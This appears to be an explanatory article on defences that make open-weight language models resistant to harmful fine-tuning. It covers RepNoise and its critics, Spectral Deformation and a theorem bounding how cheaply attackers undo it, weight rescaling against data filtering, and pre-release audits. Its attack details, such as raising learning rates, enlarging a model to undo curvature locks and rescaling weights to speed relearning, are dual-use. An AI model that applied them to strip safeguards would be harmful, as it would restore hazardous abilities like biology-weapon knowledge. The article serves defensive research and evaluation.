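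The original paper's probe results are weaker evidence, and they mostly support the critics, since probe accuracy had barely changed on the version that the group released and that Qi and colleagues tested. Even a large drop would not have proved removal, because further training may still let the model use information that a linear probe misses. Retraining tests more directly whether an attacker can recover an ability. Recovery is strong evidence against removal, but a failed attempt might only mean that someone chose the wrong training.

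Rosati and colleagues had counted two similar tests of their own as successes, although harmfulness rose in both. At least in the obedience test, they had weighted the terms of RepNoise's loss differently, so the two papers did not test the same model.

The two groups also measured harmfulness differently. Rosati's group averaged ratings from 1 to 5, which shows how harmful a typical answer is. On HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues reported the share of answers with the highest rating. That share is more informative about whether the ability to give harmful answers was removed, because even a modest share of fully harmful answers shows that the model can still produce them.

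### What the critics conceded

Qi and colleagues credit both defences as early progress and expect that later versions could be more durable. They acknowledge that Rosati's group had already reported RepNoise's weakness at high learning rates. They also consulted the group to check that they had implemented the method correctly, and thank Rosati for comments on the manuscript. Their main complaint is that evaluations can easily make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

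They also accept that such defences may still make attacks take more effort in some cases, although they did not measure this. For instance, if only some runs of an attack succeed, the attacker has to make extra attempts. For RepNoise the extra effort is small, because five attempts would take a little over two hours by the group's own estimate of attack time.

A defence can also be useful under a weaker threat model, such as one where users damage a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues count such a defence as progress, provided that its developers say which threats it covers. They compare this to the certification of safes, where one rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a model would specify the kinds of training it resists and for how long. This weaker standard helps RepNoise only a little, because harmless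 training also undid it. However, half of that evidence comes from examples chosen because they tend to weaken safeguards.

They advise researchers to repeat attacks with different random seeds and report the worst result, to use well-tested training code, and to either test a defence against the full range of attacks it is said to resist or narrow the claim. They also advise against calling a method "unlearning" until unrelated training has failed to restore the ability.

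### Tampering as a standard test

Rosati co-wrote *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) with Che, Casper and others. It argues that evaluators should test models by changing their weights or activations as well as by trying different prompts. The team tested unlearning and safety training methods against both kinds of attack. They found that a few underlying factors account for much of the variation in how well models resist different attacks. The success of some tampering attacks also correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks that the team had held back. If this pattern holds more widely, tampering tests could help evaluators anticipate new jailbreaks, including those against models whose weights are private.

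Researchers have also begun to standardize the tests. *TamperBench* (2026) combines fine-tuning attacks, defences and evaluations in one toolkit, which its developers describe as the first of its kind. It measures both harmfulness and general capability after tampering, so researchers can tell whether a model scores low on harmfulness because it still refuses or because it no longer works.

Supervised fine-tuning is not the only concern. In a 2024 paper on reverse preference attacks, Rosati and colleagues judged defence difficult there too.

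### The re-test by Rosati's own group

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues published their own re-test of RepNoise in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They adopted improvements from the ICLR paper, including shuffled data, and ran each attack with three random seeds. They used models that researchers had already trained and released, to avoid mistakes in rebuilding other people's defences.

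The main comparison used a different model and task from the 2024 experiment: an 8-billion-parameter Llama (the paper gives its version as both 3 and 3.1) and WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology. A defended model should do badly on these questions, even after further training. The group trained the models on 1,020 of the questions and tested them on 255 others. Before this training, the RepNoise model answered 33 per cent correctly and the undefended model 48 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. An attack succeeded if the model scored above 60 per cent.

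In a second comparison, the group again used the harmful questions in BeaverTails, this time with separate training and test data. An attack counted as successful if the classifier judged more than 60 per cent of the answers harmful. The table gives the average number of training steps before an attack succeeded.

| Learning rate | Biology, no defence | Biology, RepNoise | Harmful questions, no defence | Harmful questions, RepNoise |
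|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93 | Not within 510 | 293 | Not within 2,597 |
| Second | 30 | 40 | 96 | 216 |
| Third | 20 | 30 | 76 | 143 |
| Fourth | 20 | 30 | 63 | 130 |
| Highest | 10 | 33 | 40 | 63 |

On the biology questions, RepNoise delayed the attack's success by only 10 to 23 steps at all but the lowest learning rate. Some of this delay may reflect the defended model's lower starting score. At the lowest rate, RepNoise slowed training substantially, and after 510 steps the model had reached only 47 per cent, about where the undefended model began. But the attacker chooses the learning rate, so this offers little security. None of the ten earlier defences in the comparison withstood attacks at every learning rate.

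The results on harmful questions are somewhat better for RepNoise. At the lowest rate, the classifier labelled only about 10 per cent of answers harmful when training ended. At the other rates, attacks on RepNoise took roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as many steps as attacks on the undefended model. This comparison is rough because the undefended model was a version of Llama 3.1, while the released RepNoise model is based on Llama 2. Taken at face value, the result amounts to weak resistance under the group's own conditions, but the delay is far too short to put an attack beyond most people's means.

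Rosati and colleagues also offer a new explanation for why RepNoise and similar defences had seemed to work. Where these defences held, the gradients (the slopes that training follows) became very small and the loss stopped changing. The group infers that the defences had created flat regions in the loss landscape for the harmful task. Small training steps make little progress across such a region, but larger steps can cross it, which fits the pattern in the table. The group also considered whether the defences made the gradients too noisy to follow, but averaging over more examples did not materially weaken most of the defences.

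The flatness explanation differs from the 2024 theory behind RepNoise, which held that larger gradients would make harmful weights harder to reach. It also does not depend on the defence having removed any information. The group says flatness is the explanation that best fits its measurements but does not claim to have proven it, and suggests that better control over flatness might lead to stronger defences.

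## Spectral Deformation and the proof of a limit (2025 to 2026)

By then, Rosati's group had moved from removing harmful information to slowing down the training itself. Commenting on LessWrong as domenicrosati, Rosati agreed with another researcher about the limits of unlearning and wondered whether "preventing learning" might get around them.

Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented a first version of this idea in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, at a 2025 workshop on technical AI governance. They described a way to "lock" a model by making further training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. They compared the lock to digital rights management, the technical locks that publishers put on films and e-books. Anti-circumvention laws forbid breaking those locks, so even a weak lock has some force. The comparison suits this lock well because the group later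 proved that an informed attacker can break it.

That proof is in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, which Rosati and colleagues posted on 21 February 2026 and submitted to the machine learning conference ICML. The convergence rate is how quickly training reaches a low error. The paper also contains the full version of the method, Spectral Deformation (SpecDef).

### Why high curvature forces small steps

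Training moves the weights downhill on the loss, and curvature is how quickly the slope changes along the way. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands higher on the other side. If this keeps happening, the error grows and training diverges. To avoid this in a direction with curvature $\lambda$, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate below $2/\lambda$.

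A model with two weights shows how to change the curvature without changing the output. Let

$$y = a \cdot b \cdot x, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2,$$

where $t$ is the target. The curvature in $a$ is $b^2x^2$. With $a = b = 1$ and $x = 1$, it is 1. Now set $b = 1{,}000$ and $a = 1/1{,}000$. The product is still 1, so the model gives the same answer to every input, but the curvature in $a$ is now 1,000,000. With $b$ held fixed, the limit on the learning rate falls from 2 to 0.000002.

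At a learning rate of 0.000001, $a$ still corrects its error in one step, because its slope has become much steeper. The tiny rate slows down everything else it governs. Suppose a third weight, with a curvature of 1, has to learn a separate task. At a rate of 0.000001, each step removes a millionth of its remaining error, so halving the error takes about 693,000 steps. At a rate of 0.5, which was safe before the change, halving it took one step. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so a small enough update may have no effect.

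For a whole network, the group uses a classical result for Nesterov's method, the fastest possible kind of training that relies only on slopes. On a bowl-shaped loss, the number of steps $k$ that brings the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum is

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1.$$

Here $\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|$ is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal, and $L$ is at least as large as the highest curvature. If $L$ grows a millionfold, $k$ grows about a thousandfold. The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a larger $L$ weakens the guarantee of fast training but doesn't prove that every attack will be slow. The case for SpecDef therefore also needs experiments.

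Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow training and rejected both. A defender could try to trap the attacker in a poor local minimum, but these are rare in large networks and hard to find, and noisy training can escape them. Increasing the distance between the starting weights and the harmful weights does not work well either, because the two are close together and gradient ascent, which the group had used in 2024, has failed to move them far enough apart.

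### How SpecDef works

The weights of a layer form a matrix, which stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, written $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$ and so on from the largest down. Another matrix, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss and holds all of its second derivatives. The Hessian's largest singular value is the highest curvature. For a model with billions of weights, the Hessian is far too large to write out, so a defender needs a way to control the curvature through the weights alone.

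Theorem 3 provides one. In many networks, a block of the Hessian is a product of three matrices, $A$, $B$ and $C$, where $B$ is the weight matrix of one layer and the other two depend on the rest of the network. With $H$ for the Hessian, the theorem gives a lower bound:

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge \sigma_1(B) \cdot \max_{i,\,j} \big[\, c_i\,\sigma_i(A) \cdot d_j\,\sigma_j(C) \,\big].$$

The factors $c_i$ and $d_j$ are cosines that measure how closely the three matrices' stretching directions align, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (aligned). If the other factors stay the same, multiplying $\sigma_1(B)$ by 1,000 also multiplies the guaranteed minimum curvature by 1,000. The guarantee is weak when the directions barely align, so SpecDef changes several layers and many singular values in each.

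The program runs once, before release:

1. It selects a few layers, in most of the experiments five at random.
2. Next to each, it inserts an extra layer that at first passes its input on unchanged.
3. It breaks the selected layer's weights down into directions and singular values, then multiplies the largest singular values, usually the top 25, by a constant $\alpha$.
4. It sets the extra layer to shrink the same directions by the same factor.

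Together the two layers compute what the original layer did, as with $1{,}000 \times 1/1{,}000$ in the toy model. Treating ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model, takes less than 15 seconds.

A developer can choose $\alpha$ by finding the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns and starting from its reciprocal. Many language models learn nothing below $10^{-6}$, which suggests a multiplier of one million, though smaller multipliers were enough in several experiments.

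SpecDef uses no harmful examples, so the attacker's choice of data matters much less than it did for RepNoise. But SpecDef also hinders fine-tuning on harmless data.

### Results against ordinary fine-tuning

The main test used a version of Llama 3.1 from which ELM, an earlier unlearning method, had erased hazardous biology knowledge. The group applied SpecDef and then trained the model on questions from WMDP-bio, with the same learning rates, number of runs and success threshold as in the re-test of RepNoise. They repeated the attack with harmful questions from BeaverTails. A run counted as diverged if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubled.

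| Multiplier | Biology questions | Harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeded in 26 to 120 steps | Attack succeeded in 40 to 293 steps |
| 1,000 | Every run diverged at four of the five rates | Some runs diverged at every rate |
| 2,500 | Every run diverged at every rate | Some runs diverged at every rate |
| 10,000 | Every run diverged at every rate | Every run diverged at the highest rate only |
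| 1,000,000 | Every run diverged at every rate | Every run diverged at every rate |

At a multiplier of 10,000, the biology runs broke down almost immediately and ended with 19 to 22 per cent of answers correct, no better than guessing. The harmful questions were a harder test. At the same multiplier and the second-lowest learning rate, the share of harmful answers averaged 28 per cent with a standard deviation of 43 points, so the outcome depended heavily on the seed.

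Too small a multiplier can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, an attack with harmful questions took 293 steps on the undefended model but only 33 at a multiplier of 1,000, and 67 per cent of the answers were harmful at the end. Rosati and colleagues expected this, because higher curvature also means larger gradients, which speed up training as long as the steps don't diverge. They intend SpecDef only for high multipliers. A developer would have to test the setting before release, since the wrong one could leave the model more vulnerable than it was without the defence.

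The pattern was the same on GPT-OSS-20B, which the group attacked with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Every run diverged at a multiplier of 10,000. At a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, the attack succeeded in about 16 steps, compared with 580 on the undefended model.

The group also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after an earlier method had trained it not to produce nudity. Retraining the unprotected generator brought the count of nudity in its test images back to 311. With IMMA, an earlier defence for image models, the count was 128, and with SpecDef it was zero. A generator that no longer produced recognizable pictures would also have a count of zero, so the count alone does not show whether the generator still worked.

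The group tried three training methods that take curvature into account and so might cope better: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Muon did best, but all its runs diverged at a multiplier of 100,000.

Before any attack, SpecDef changed the model's scores on five benchmarks by at most one point, even at a multiplier of one billion. This easily satisfies the stability condition, but SpecDef does not preserve trainability at all.

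The group counts a collapsed model as a successful defence, following Henderson and colleagues' work on self-destructing models. This makes sense if the aim is to deny an attacker a working harmful model. But a school or business that fine-tunes the model for its own purposes would also break it and, as the group warned in 2024, would have a reason to undo the defence. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions could tie particular singular values to particular kinds of data, so that only some training would fail.

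### The limit theorem

An attacker who understands SpecDef is much better placed than one who only runs ordinary fine-tuning. The defence rewrites the weights without changing what the model computes, and an attacker can rewrite them again. The group proves in two steps how much work this takes.

Theorem 7 shows that a defence must work through the weight matrices to raise curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded in size and that the other parts of the network, such as its activation functions, cannot amplify signals much or change their slope abruptly. These assumptions are fairly mild, and the group extends the results to common architectures, including the Transformers behind current language models, under further technical conditions.

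Theorem 8 then gives the price of undoing such a defence. Let $M$ be the largest singular value among the defended weight matrices. An attacker can bring it down to

$$M^{1/k}$$

by making the model about $k$ times larger. If $M$ is one million, doubling the size brings it down to 1,000, and a model six times as large brings it down to 10. To reach a target $s$, the attacker needs

$$k = \frac{\log M}{\log s}.$$

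This favours the attacker. When the defender raises the singular values a thousandfold, from one million to one billion, the size needed to get back to 10 grows by only half, from six times to nine times.

The theorem sets an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs to lower the singular values. Easier attacks may exist, though the group considers them unlikely. In places, Rosati and colleagues apply the result to any method that tries to maximize the time needed for harmful training, but the formal proof covers only methods that raise curvature. For the rest, they argue less formally that other ways of slowing training fail. They report that defences that flatten the loss landscape, as RepNoise appears to, are even easier to defeat.

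The group measured the increase in model size in practice with SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters that produces no text when a request is harmful. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning removed this safeguard. Applying SpecDef to every layer increased the model to 876 million parameters. Restoring fast training then required a model about 4 times larger than the 876-million-parameter one at a multiplier of 100,000, about 6 times larger at one million and about 10 times larger at ten million.

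At the highest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The paper gives the final size as 4.99 billion parameters, which is closer to six times 876 million than to ten, although the group left some layers out of the count. Either way, a good home computer could handle it. A tenfold increase would be a more serious obstacle for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but the group did not test the attack on a fully defended model that large. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the group had enough computing power to test only one defended layer, and a small increase in size was enough.

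### Safety without security

In the safety regime, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, a company might accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, or a model in training might pick up unsafe behaviour because it earns a higher reward. Rosati and colleagues argue that making training harder is useful in these cases, and that it may also help a developer show that it acted responsibly. In the security regime, they think convergence-rate control cannot provide guarantees. It would stop people with little skill or computing power, but not a state that wanted help with weapons.

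This is much less than Rosati hoped for in 2024, when he still thought it worthwhile to stop everyone who could not train a model from scratch. An attacker who enlarges a defended model tenfold and fine-tunes it briefly still needs far fewer resources than training from scratch would take. In the safety regime, the problem is that the people most likely to weaken safeguards by accident are those with a legitimate reason to fine-tune, and SpecDef stops them from fine-tuning.

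The group hopes that more traditional methods can provide security, but the paper only names them as directions for future work. With hardware attestation, a chip proves what software it is running. Functional encryption lets someone compute a chosen result from encrypted data without seeing the rest. Model compilation converts a model into a form that runs but is harder to alter. These methods would make a model less open, since the point of publishing weights is that people can inspect and change them. None of them would by itself stop people from jailbreaking a model or training another model to imitate its answers.

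### Filtering harmful text out of the training data

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered a model's pretraining data, the text it first learns from. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes this as over ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. Some of the institute's researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*.

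The February 2026 comparison by Rosati's group gave filtering some support. At the highest learning rate, the filtered model took 126 steps to pass 60 per cent on the biology questions, compared with 66 for TAR, the next best of the earlier defences. The filtered model still failed. The comparison is only approximate because the other defences were applied to a Llama model and filtering was tested on a different one.

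In October the group disputed the explanation for this resistance. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that the amount of harmful information in a released model can't by itself guarantee a minimum number of training steps. Two models can give the same answers and hold the same information while one learns much faster, as the two versions of $a \cdot b \cdot x$ do. Any guarantee based on information would therefore have to hold for the fastest version.

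Their most extreme example is a layer whose output is constant. The output contains no information about the right answer, so the mutual information is zero, yet in a special case one training step restores the ability because the features that feed the layer and the gradients are still intact. RepNoise was designed to avoid leaving such features behind by acting on every layer, so the example does not directly refute it. But in the theory behind RepNoise, the goal was low mutual information, and Rosati's group has now proved that zero mutual information in a representation guarantees nothing about how fast an attacker can recover the ability.

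The order of training also matters. In experiments with Pythia, a small open model, the group introduced a fixed amount of material on a harmless task at different points in training. The later they introduced it, the faster the model tended to relearn the task afterwards.

The group then re-tested the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. In a single pass, they rescaled some of the weights without changing the model's answers. After 293 training steps, the filtered model scored 58.5 per cent on the biology questions it had trained on. With rescaling, it scored 69.3 per cent, close to an unfiltered model's 68.9 per cent. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once these differences are taken into account.

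The results don't fully support that conclusion. On questions that the models had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0 per cent and the unfiltered model 60.0, so part of the gap remained. The main comparison is also between a filtered model that the group had sped up and an unfiltered one that it had not. By its own argument, the group should have compared the fastest version of each. It ran each attack only three times, and it limits its finding to these runs and this amount of training. The experiment does show that a simple comparison of training speeds can exaggerate what filtering achieves. Filtering may still help, because a model that has never read a dangerous text has to get the information from somewhere else.

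### Partial locks, audits and release decisions

Work on locks has continued outside Rosati's group. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, makes each training step require more computing resources. The method replaces a block in every layer with a much deeper, narrower stack of about the same total size. It first trains each stack to copy the block it replaces, then trains the whole model to match the original's predictions. Running the model requires only the current layer's activations, but training requires storing those of every layer, so training memory grows with depth. The change also makes standard fine-tuning recipes less likely to work.

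Sakamoto and colleagues report that their lock withstands attackers who know exactly how it works. Rosati's theorem does not directly contradict this, because it concerns the number of steps, not the memory each step takes. But RepNoise and TAR also looked strong in their developers' own tests, and independent attacks would be much better evidence.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer publishes most of the weights and protects a small safety-critical part, for example by encrypting it. This is close to the direction Rosati's group recommends. But its threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that doing so takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. A determined attacker would probably try this, so the proposal belongs mainly to the safety regime.

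The UK AI Security Institute puts less weight on tamper-resistant methods, noting that dozens of training examples can undo current ones within minutes. It also prioritizes careful selection of training data and full-access audits, in which evaluators fine-tune a model for harm before release to find out how dangerous it could become. *TamperBench* shows why such audits are necessary. It tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

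*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) takes a similarly broad view, listing 16 unsolved problems that range from training data and evaluation to monitoring models after release. Frank Rudzicz, one of Rosati's supervisors, is a co-author.

Audits matter most if a developer is prepared to act on a bad result. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and judged the techniques for reducing their risks immature. The UK institute considers keeping the weights private a strong defence for systems that turn out to be high-risk. It also suggests releasing a model in stages, so that a developer can watch how people use it before giving up control of the weights.
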